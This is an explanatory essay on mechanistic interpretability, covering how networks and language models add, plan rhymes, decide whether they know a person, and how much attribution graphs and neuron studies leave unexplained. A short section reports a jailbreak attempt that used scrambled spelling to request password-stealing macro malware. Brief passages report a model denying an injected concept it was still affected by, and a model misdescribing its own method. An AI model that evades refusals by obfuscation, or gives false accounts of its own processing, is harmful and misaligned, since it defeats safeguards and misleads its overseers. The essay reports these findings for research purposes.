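Not all networks that learn modular addition do it this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the procedure described above "the Clock" and trained similar networks to add modulo 59. The Clock has to multiply values that come from a by values that come from b, and attention makes this easy. In a network whose attention they had held constant, they found a different procedure, which they called "the Pizza".

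The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, so the direction of the midpoint gives away the sum. (Some pairs with the same sum, like 7 and 9, have a midpoint in exactly the opposite direction, so each answer gets two facing slices of the pizza.) The trouble comes with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formula for the scores shows the same weakness:

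score(c) = Σₖ |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The first factor is the only difference from the Clock, and it shrinks toward zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues isolated circles with k = 17, 3 and 44 in their Pizza network. For two numbers that differ by 26, the factor is 0.03 on the first circle, 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third, so the other two can still identify the sum. When they left the network only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three it got 91.4%, while a Clock network with three got all of them right.

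Both networks learned the same task, and someone who knew only their results could not have guessed that one of them has a weak spot at opposite numbers. Either procedure suits the task with enough circles, though the Pizza can lose fewer of them if an engineer wants to shrink the network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the difference as fairly superficial. It argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. If that is right, they share an algorithm at one level of description and differ at a lower one, and whether the difference matters depends on what the user plans to do with the network.

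Researchers can also miss an algorithm by using the wrong mathematics to look for it, so failing to find one doesn't show that the network has none. Networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime number too, but early analyses found a jumble of all possible frequencies, and multiplication seemed less interpretable than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to the analysis, which used frequencies suited to addition. With frequencies suited to multiplication, only a few stand out, and they show that the network uses logarithms to convert multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so they can be multiplied by adding the exponents. The result, 3⁵, leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, as does 2 × 6 = 12.

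### How language models add

Large language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, so there is less reason to expect a single tidy procedure. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the attribution graph, two paths run side by side. One deals in rough sizes: a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other deals only in last digits, and a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 feeds a feature for sums that end in 5. Between them they single out 95. (The model's own description of its method, when asked, is a different one.)

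The last-digit path amounts to a memorized table. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so a table can cover them all, and most people have memorized the same one. The rough path can be slightly off without changing the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85, while an estimate of 89 is closer to 85. If the model in effect takes the nearest number with the right last digit, it will be right as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. A graph for one sum can't establish that the estimate always stays that close.

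The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where it helped predict the minute at which an observation ended. They also found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to a year just before the journal began. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. To judge whether this mechanism is reliable, a user therefore has to consider more than explicit sums.

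Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a less favorable conclusion about some open models, including Llama3-8B. They found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for correct arithmetic, and they examined what each one responds to. On the prompt "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to results that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron slightly raises the score of the right answer, and together these increases give 158 the highest score.

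An automatic procedure sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these. Nikankin and colleagues then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29% on problems that type should help with, and by less on other problems. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorized list of sums.

A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described something that looks much more like an algorithm. They studied addition of numbers from 0 to 99 and found that the models represent a number a roughly as a helix:

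helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term is a straight line that grows with the number. The others are circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, and C is a table of fitted weights. To add, the models appear to rotate the circles as the Clock does. With 36 and 59, the circle of period 10 puts the numbers at 6/10 and 9/10 of a turn. Together they make one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the correct last digit. On the circle of period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, the position of 95. Neighboring numbers on this circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so with a little noise it would not settle the answer without the other circles.

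Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition through the layers of GPT-J, an older open model. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers together at the last token. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer. To test this, they pasted the fitted helix for the first number into a run on a different addition problem. This restored most of the right answer's score, nearly as much as pasting in the real activations.

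Much of the evidence for these two accounts fits together, although they sound incompatible and both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The response of a neuron that detects even numbers repeats every 2 numbers, and the response of one that detects sums ending in 5 repeats every 10. A helix may look like a collection of such neurons to someone who examines one neuron at a time. Nikankin and colleagues accept earlier findings of periodic features in models' addition and say that these features are part of a more complex mechanism.

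How the parts are organized is still in dispute. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one stage that builds a representation of the sum and another that reads it, whereas Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered set of rules that push separately toward the answer. The answer depends on how the model gets from the helices of the two numbers to the helix of their sum, a computation that Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate. If a bag of heuristics carries it out, each team is right about a different part of the process. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together, and they find that the helix of the sum matters less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Their case is even weaker outside addition and subtraction. On whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix captured less of what the model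 uses than a generic statistical summary did.

Whether a mechanism is called an algorithm or a bag of heuristics is a poor guide to how well the model adds. On the 10,000 sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. If GPT-J uses the Clock, its method is sound but it still gets about one sum in five wrong, presumably because it carries out the steps imprecisely. A bag of heuristics that worked 98% of the time would be more reliable, at least for numbers in that range.

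### Choosing the rhyme first

A writer who improvises a rhyming couplet may reach the end of the second line and find no word that both rhymes and makes sense. Picking the last word first avoids this, and Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes seems to do so. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

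The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. They promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like," and when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit." The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder misses some of the plans.

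This method seems well suited to couplets, but it may not be typical of language models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require more evidence of planning than a representation of a future word in the activations. The representation must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and shape the words before it so that they lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is", an internal "Austin" after "Texas" wouldn't meet the second condition, since a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

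One study tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is," where the model has to choose "an" over "a" because the next word is "accountant." The smallest models always chose "a." The largest model was planning one word ahead, since it usually chose "an" correctly and did worse when the researchers switched off its "accountant" features.

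On couplets, the same models planned much less. A typical circuit writes most of the second line without any plan, detects that the line is about to end, and retrieves the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the features for the rhyme sound. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is decent given that they rhymed only about 60% of the time without interference. However, the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had, so the models were planning forward but hardly at all backward.

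Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, are more optimistic. They tested 23 open models and found signs of both kinds of planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain," they took the average difference in activations between lines with the two endings and added it at the end of the first line. They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply the missing word. With the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick," for instance, the model would see only the words up to "every." The models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line were already leading to it.

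Part of the disagreement may come from where the researchers intervened. In most of the models that Maar and colleagues tested, the intervention worked at the last word of the first line but had little effect at the line break. Changing the representation of the last word may mainly change the sound that the model later retrieves to produce a rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two positions. In large models from three families, the coming rhyme could be read from the activations at the line break, but replacing those activations with ones from a different couplet changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

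Two models can write equally good couplets by different methods, one by choosing a word in advance and the other by looking up a sound when the rhyme is due. The second method may be good enough for a simple couplet, but it would probably work less well for a joke, where the whole line has to set up the last word.

Planning matters more in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied a recurrent network (one that passes its own activations back to itself at each step) that had learned the game by trial and error. It looked for plans, meaning complete sequences of future actions, and examined their causal role in the network's play. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later reverse-engineered much of the mechanism.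 Some activations form a map of the board that shows, for each square, how strongly the network tends to move in a particular direction there, either soon or much later. Other parts of the network build these markings up into a path.

The same network's solve rate rises by 4.7% when researchers give it extra time to compute by showing it the opening position ten times before its first move. This makes sense if the network uses the time to improve a plan. Sokoban is also an easy case to judge, because the rules are fixed and nobody disputes the goal. Looking ahead is the right kind of method for a game in which mistakes can't be undone.

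### Familiar names

One mechanism that doesn't suit its goal is the one that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. Ideally, the model would answer when it has the information and otherwise indicate that it doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues gave it an unfamiliar name, asking which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. The graph contains a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

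When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered basketball. His name activated features for known people and known answers, and these suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features on the Batkin question, the model gave a seemingly random sport instead of an apology, in one case chess.

The arrangement works well for athletes and their sports, because a model that recognizes a famous athlete nearly always knows the sport. It works less well for other questions. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks," a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined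 to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

Familiarity with a name is a proxy for knowing the answer to a question about that person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recognizes 1,000 names and answers whenever a name is familiar. If it can correctly state the occupations of 980 of these people, it gives at most 20 false answers about occupations. If it can name a publication by only 300 of them, the same mechanism in the same model can produce up to 700 false answers about publications.

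The account has gaps. As with the Dallas prompt, the researchers needed very strong interventions, and activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline to answer. The part of the mechanism they found is still useful because it suggests that questions about details of people who are famous for something else are risky.

### Fit for what, and where?

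Whether a mechanism suits its task depends on the goal and on the situations in which the network will work, and even a detailed description of the mechanism's features and connections can't supply either. The familiarity mechanism is unsuitable if the model should answer only when it knows and people will ask it about more than athletes. It might be fine for someone who wanted a lively quiz partner and didn't mind mistakes. Similarly, the Clock is perfect for a user who wants remainders but useless for one who wants sums.

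Even when the goal of a task is clear, the mechanism found may not show whether the model's algorithm suits it. Lindsey and colleagues described to the model a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and had it choose one further symptom to ask about. It chose chest pain, which they consider an excellent question because the answer helps to distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. In the graph, the breathlessness and swollen ankles activate features for heart failure, as they should. But the features for acute coronary syndrome get only weak input from any of his symptoms, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses or had arrived at a good question in some other way. A doctor would want to know which it was, because a habit of asking about chest pain would work well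 for this patient and badly for some others.

Heuristics can also deserve trust, because they can be entirely reliable within a known range. The table of last digits in Claude's addition is a list of memorized facts, but it needs only 100 entries, so it can be complete. Doctors, pilots and accountants routinely rely on rules of thumb, and the thermostat worked well for ten winters even though its rule used the sensor's temperature in place of the room's. A general method may even be worse than a heuristic if the network executes it badly, as GPT-J's addition suggests.

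This defense of heuristics applies only when a heuristic's range is known, and the range can be hard to find by inspecting the mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues tried to explain why Llama3-8B gets some problems wrong. On average, slightly more heuristics applied to those problems than to the ones it got right, although they had expected fewer. The neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Running all 10,000 two-digit sums would tell us more about which ones a model gets wrong than inspecting its heuristics would.

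That option isn't available when nobody can list the inputs in advance, as with questions about people or patients. A general method then has an advantage, because the argument that it works also covers untried cases, provided the network carries it out accurately. With a heuristic, the user needs some other way to notice that a case falls outside the range where it works. A company that knew about the familiarity mechanism, for instance, could have its model look up every citation before giving it, however famous the author.

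## How much of the model do these accounts leave out?

The Dallas prompt, the rabbit couplet and the question about Michael Batkin are all cases where circuit tracing worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is informal, and another team might well arrive at a different share, because Lindsey and colleagues picked the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying.

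Whether a quarter is enough depends on the question. One clear example is enough to show that a language model can plan a rhyme, but process knowledge of a model that will answer millions of questions requires knowing how it handles typical ones. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "undoubtedly a biased sample." The successes are a poor guide to the rest because the prompts on which the method fails may involve different mechanisms.

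Even in a successful account, the features don't reproduce all of the network's activity, the method doesn't model some parts of the network at all, and researchers remove most of each graph to make it readable. Researchers have measured several of these losses, but in different units, so nobody can combine them into a single percentage.

### Activity that the features miss

A transcoder only approximates the output of an MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized reconstruction error for this approximation. It is roughly the squared difference between the true output and the approximation, divided by the squared size of the true output. If a layer's true output were the numbers 3 and 4 and the transcoder produced 3 and 3, the squared difference would be 1, the squared size would be 9 + 16 = 25, and the error would be 4%. The error was about 11.5% for the largest transcoder for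 their 18-layer research model. It was 21.7% for the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, although that transcoder had three times as many features and used more of them on each token.

A missing fifth of the activity could be harmless, or it could contain whatever decides the answer. One way to find out is to run the replacement model without corrections. In this test, the 18-layer model's replacement matched it only about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by using only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out "boring" tokens. The two models would presumably agree more often on everyday text, where many words are easy to predict.

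Two further scores measure how much of an attribution graph researchers can read. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or the prompt rather than from error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt. Error nodes have no inputs, so a path that leads back to one ends there. For the text "Examiner interviews are available via," where the next word is "telephone," the completeness score is 0.80 and the replacement score is 0.61.

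The replacement score is lower because losses compound. Imagine tracing an answer backward and picking one input at random at each node, with stronger inputs more likely. If errors supply 20% of the input to every node, the chance of still being on a readable path is 80% after one step, 64% after two, 51% after three and 33% after five. In general, if errors supply a share e of each node's input, the share that survives n steps is

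(1 − e)ⁿ

This simple formula fits the real scores surprisingly well. When Ameisen and colleagues analyzed the "telephone" prompt with single-layer transcoders instead of a cross-layer one, the completeness score was almost the same (0.78 instead of 0.80), but the replacement score was much lower (0.37 instead of 0.61). According to the formula, a score of 0.80 per step falls to 0.61 after about 2.2 steps, and a score of 0.78 per step falls to 0.37 after 4. These step counts are close to the average path lengths for a different prompt, an analogy about capital cities, which were 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the single-layer ones.

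The cross-layer transcoder seems to do better mainly because its paths are shorter, not because it explains each step better. A cross-layer transcoder can merge stages that the model goes through one at a time, as it may have done with the Copenhagen features. Merging them raises the replacement score, even though the shorter paths then leave out steps the model takes.

Researchers can also express what a sparse autoencoder leaves out in terms of training compute. A language model's loss is, roughly, how poorly it predicts the next word on average, and training with more compute lowers it. Researchers replace the model's real activations with the autoencoder's output, measure how much the loss rises, and estimate how much compute it would take to train a model with that higher loss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, put this at less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the original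 compute for the best autoencoders of the time. That was the effect of one autoencoder at one layer, and studying circuits of features requires several. OpenAI reported in the same year that GPT-4 with an autoencoder inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Bushnaq thinks many people missed this because almost all papers report the loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same on that scale as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but it is much worse, because each further improvement takes more compute as the loss falls. The conversion to compute is rough, however. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that Bushnaq's claim seemed true but that it is hard to find the right curve relating loss to compute.

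### A refusal that nobody could trace

Errors are far more common on some prompts than on others. Ameisen and colleagues describe an attempt to trick a model into writing malware by asking for an office macro that searches for passwords, using scrambled spelling and random capitals. The model refused, and its graph contained features for refusing that were active just before the reply. But almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not find out where the refusal came from.

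The model may have unscrambled the words and recognized a request for malware, or it may refuse anything that looks garbled. A user would want to know which, because a model that refuses garbled text would also refuse people who type badly, and it might comply with the malware request if it were typed correctly.

Ameisen and colleagues don't find this failure surprising, since the prompt was so unlike typical text. But process knowledge would be most useful for unusual inputs like this one, where a performance record helps least.

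Researchers call the activity that features fail to capture "dark matter." If it consisted only of concepts missing from the dictionary, a large enough dictionary would capture it. Ameisen and colleagues got better graphs from larger dictionaries, though with diminishing returns. But Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found signs that some of the dark matter is of another kind. Large autoencoders mostly had high error on the same passages as small ones. A linear formula could predict about half of the error from the model's activations, and the other half seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features. If so, larger dictionaries may never capture all of the dark matter.

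These accounts can also leave out most of a model's activity. In a comment on a 2026 Anthropic paper, Viswanath quotes its estimate that the J-lens, a newer tool for reading a model's internal states, accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. Viswanath then injected the part of a concept that the J-lens does not capture into a Llama model. The model generated text denying the injection, but the injection still affected it.

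### What frozen attention hides

Error nodes mark the places where something is missing, but the frozen attention patterns leave gaps that are not marked. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model was asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered "B." The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)." That is accurate, but it doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

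The model seems to make its choice when attention at the end of the prompt draws on option B rather than on A or C. Because the attention pattern is frozen, the graph includes the result of this choice but doesn't explain it. A low share of error nodes wouldn't show that the explanation is complete, because the completeness and replacement scores cover only what flows through the frozen pattern. A graph could in principle score 1.0 on both and still omit how the model chose B.

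With further work, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and they showed through interventions that these features play a crucial role. They suspect that the model attends to whichever option these features are active on, but they admit this involves a good deal of conjecture.

The same problem can arise even with very simple behavior. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt," Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally." The graph shows that the name came from the earlier "Sally," which a reader could have guessed, but not why the model attended to that word. Earlier methods had explained this in small attention-only models, where a head attends to a word that came after an earlier "Aunt." Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method may be a step backward in such cases, and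 say that leaving out attention made some of their graphs "essentially useless."

The difficulty comes from how attention works. An attention score is a product of two quantities, one from the token that attends and one from the token it might attend to. If features make up both, the product splits into one term for each pair of features:

(q₁ + q₂)(k₁ + k₂) = q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ + q₂k₂

Two features on each side give four terms. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder has an average of 235 active features per token, which would give 55,225 terms for one attention head and one pair of tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath et al., 2025) extended attribution graphs with this kind of breakdown, so researchers can now ask which pairs of features led a head to attend to one option and not another. This supplies much of what was missing, but it adds many more terms to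 interpret.

Attribution graphs also omit inactive features. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the question about Michael Jordan, it matters that the "can't answer" features are inactive, but a graph of active features doesn't show them. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing the Jordan prompt with the Batkin prompt, where these features are active. Without a suitable second prompt, researchers would have to search through tens of millions of inactive features for the few whose inactivity affected the answer.

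### From graph to diagram

Pruning leaves readers with only a fraction of what the method does capture. To measure the loss, Ameisen and colleagues count the pruned nodes as unexplained and recalculate the completeness score for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model has to complete with "SG".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
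| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Fifty-five nodes are still a lot to read, and this is a short prompt. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The published diagrams contain just a few boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behavior the diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary parts that they consider boring. In the graph for 36 + 59, for example, many features only indicate that the prompt is about math, and others make every number more likely.

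Leaving these features out makes sense if the reader wants to know how the model arrives at 95 rather than another number, but less sense if the reader wants to know when the mechanism will operate. Claude's last-digit feature is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, so a user would also need to understand how the model detects that there are numbers to be added.

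This loss is the easiest of all to undo because anyone can go back to the full graph, but a person can take in only so much of it. Lindsey and colleagues write that the most consistent finding of their research is the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses.

### One run of the program

Even a perfect graph for one prompt would not show the algorithm the model follows in general. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowing the algorithm a program follows from knowing what happened on a particular run. She also considers a third kind of knowledge, of how the code carries out the algorithm. Someone can have either of the first two without the other. A programmer may understand a sorting algorithm but not know that a faulty chip corrupted the results of one run, and a technician with a full log of that run may not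 know how the program would sort a different list.

An attribution graph is closer to the technician's log. It covers one output on one prompt, just as a log entry might record that the heating came on at 6:40 one morning, when the sensor read 18.7 degrees. That entry would fit both a timer and the thermostat's rule. Process knowledge has to support judgments about new situations, so it requires the general algorithm, or at least enough of it to cover the situations being judged.

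Researchers can get closer to a general account of the model by tracing many prompts, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for other places. The strength of some connections between features doesn't depend on the prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues also tried the more direct approach of mapping these connections. In principle, such a map would describe how the replacement model works in general.

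Most of the map was hard to read. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, even if the two features are never active together. Many of the strongest connections for a feature that promotes the names of games were to features with no clear relation to games. A significant proportion of even the extremely strong positive connections linked features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens, so these connections probably never affect what the model does.

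Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together made the map more readable, but it understates suppression. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so even a very important connection gets a low weight. The familiarity mechanism depends on these suppressive connections.

The direct approach worked best for addition. Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, keep only the features active on at least 10 of them, and check what each feature responds to. Most of the connections then made sense. For instance, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed features for numbers that end in 5. Few other tasks have a complete list of inputs, and the researchers mostly found the general connections difficult to understand.

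### Networks trained to be readable

The gaps so far come from explaining networks that nobody designed to be explained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained networks that are easier to explain. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without ruining its performance. One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

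This approach avoids some of the losses described above. The circuit consists of the network's own parts, so it needs no transcoder and has no error nodes. It includes the attention that the task requires. Since the researchers delete everything else, they know the circuit is enough to do the task, at least on the inputs they tested.

In a network of a given size, sparser weights make the circuits easier to interpret but the predictions worse. Larger networks offer a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of equal ability.

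*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a related design that limits how many neurons can be active at once, rather than how many connections they have. An automatic procedure used descriptions of 100 neurons to classify text, with an average accuracy of 0.866. This was 43% better than for an ordinary network that predicts text equally well. Each of 20 randomly chosen neurons responded to something a person could name, such as planning verbs, loud noises, or the moral at the end of a story.

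Sparse networks give up some capability so that people can understand them, which is the trade Lee and See had in mind. That trade might be worthwhile for a narrow job. But knowing how a small sparse network matches quotation marks is not process knowledge of Claude or GPT, which people already use and may do the same task differently. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results that use sparse networks to help explain existing ordinary networks. How much sparse networks can help people understand models like Claude and GPT depends largely on whether that approach can be extended to large models.

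### Back to neurons

Arora and colleagues had already found small circuits made of an ordinary network's own neurons, and in the fall of 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. The best-known argument came in October, in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the example that introduced many researchers to superposition. It came from an early image model in which almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata now blames the model's architecture. Improving the architecture, while keeping the size and training data the same, made at least 99% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

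For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles." In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata cautions that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

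*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports follow-up experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these experts raised the loss by only 2.9%.

The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the language model had to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off and substituted the estimates, which restored 73% of what such a substitution could restore.

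These results are impressive, but they leave out more than they seem to. Bushnaq's point about autoencoders also applies to the 2.9%. If doubling the training compute lowered a model's loss by 3% (an invented figure), a 2.9% rise would undo nearly a whole doubling. The descriptions miss about a quarter of the restorable effect of a single neuron, even before anyone tries to explain how thousands of neurons work together.

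*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a little-known group, measures how many thousands of neurons a model needs on each token. The group allowed the loss of each of 23 open models to rise by 2.9% and counted the neurons the model had to keep. In every family of ordinary models (those without experts), the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needs about 20 times as many.

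| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The group also reexamined the model that Tigges and colleagues had used. That model has a shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including the shared expert in the count raises the share of active neurons kept from the original 7.8% to about 18%.

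Nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every token. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a token with an average of 235 features, but it misses about a fifth of what the MLP layers produce. The comparison is loose because the models and measures differ, but it illustrates the tradeoff between how complete an account is and how easily a person can read it.

Explaining a single prediction may take far fewer neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for small groups of neurons that work together on many prompts. In one case, a model's prediction stayed largely the same after all the MLP computation in six layers was removed except for a group of six neurons and four neurons that are always on. Groups like this covered a substantial fraction of prompts. Many other prompts remained unexplained, either because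 the search missed the right groups or because the model's computation isn't concentrated in a few neurons.

Neurons may also mix unrelated concepts less than they appear to. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

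Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Understanding one of these neurons well may therefore provide only a small piece of the explanation. Researchers also still use learned features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise," but notes that learned features score as more interpretable than individual neurons on standard tests.

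Other researchers have been less enthusiastic about the return to neurons. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, includes several reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that humans understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

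Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts the parts whose function people can name, while Hilton is talking about how the whole model works. Someone could label nearly every part of an elevator without understanding how the brakes stop it. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and it is probably the more important one for process knowledge. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody knows whether Goodfire's techniques extend beyond open models to companies' models with secret architectures, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

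Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who developed circuit tracing, previously sought mainly a full understanding of a network's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that they now focus on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. A partial account can be enough for that if it includes the part that caused the misbehavior. In 2025, however, Lindsey and colleagues warned that circuit tracing might catch some problems by luck but had a "very significant likelihood" of missing the computations that matter for safety.

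## Could a different account fit the same evidence?

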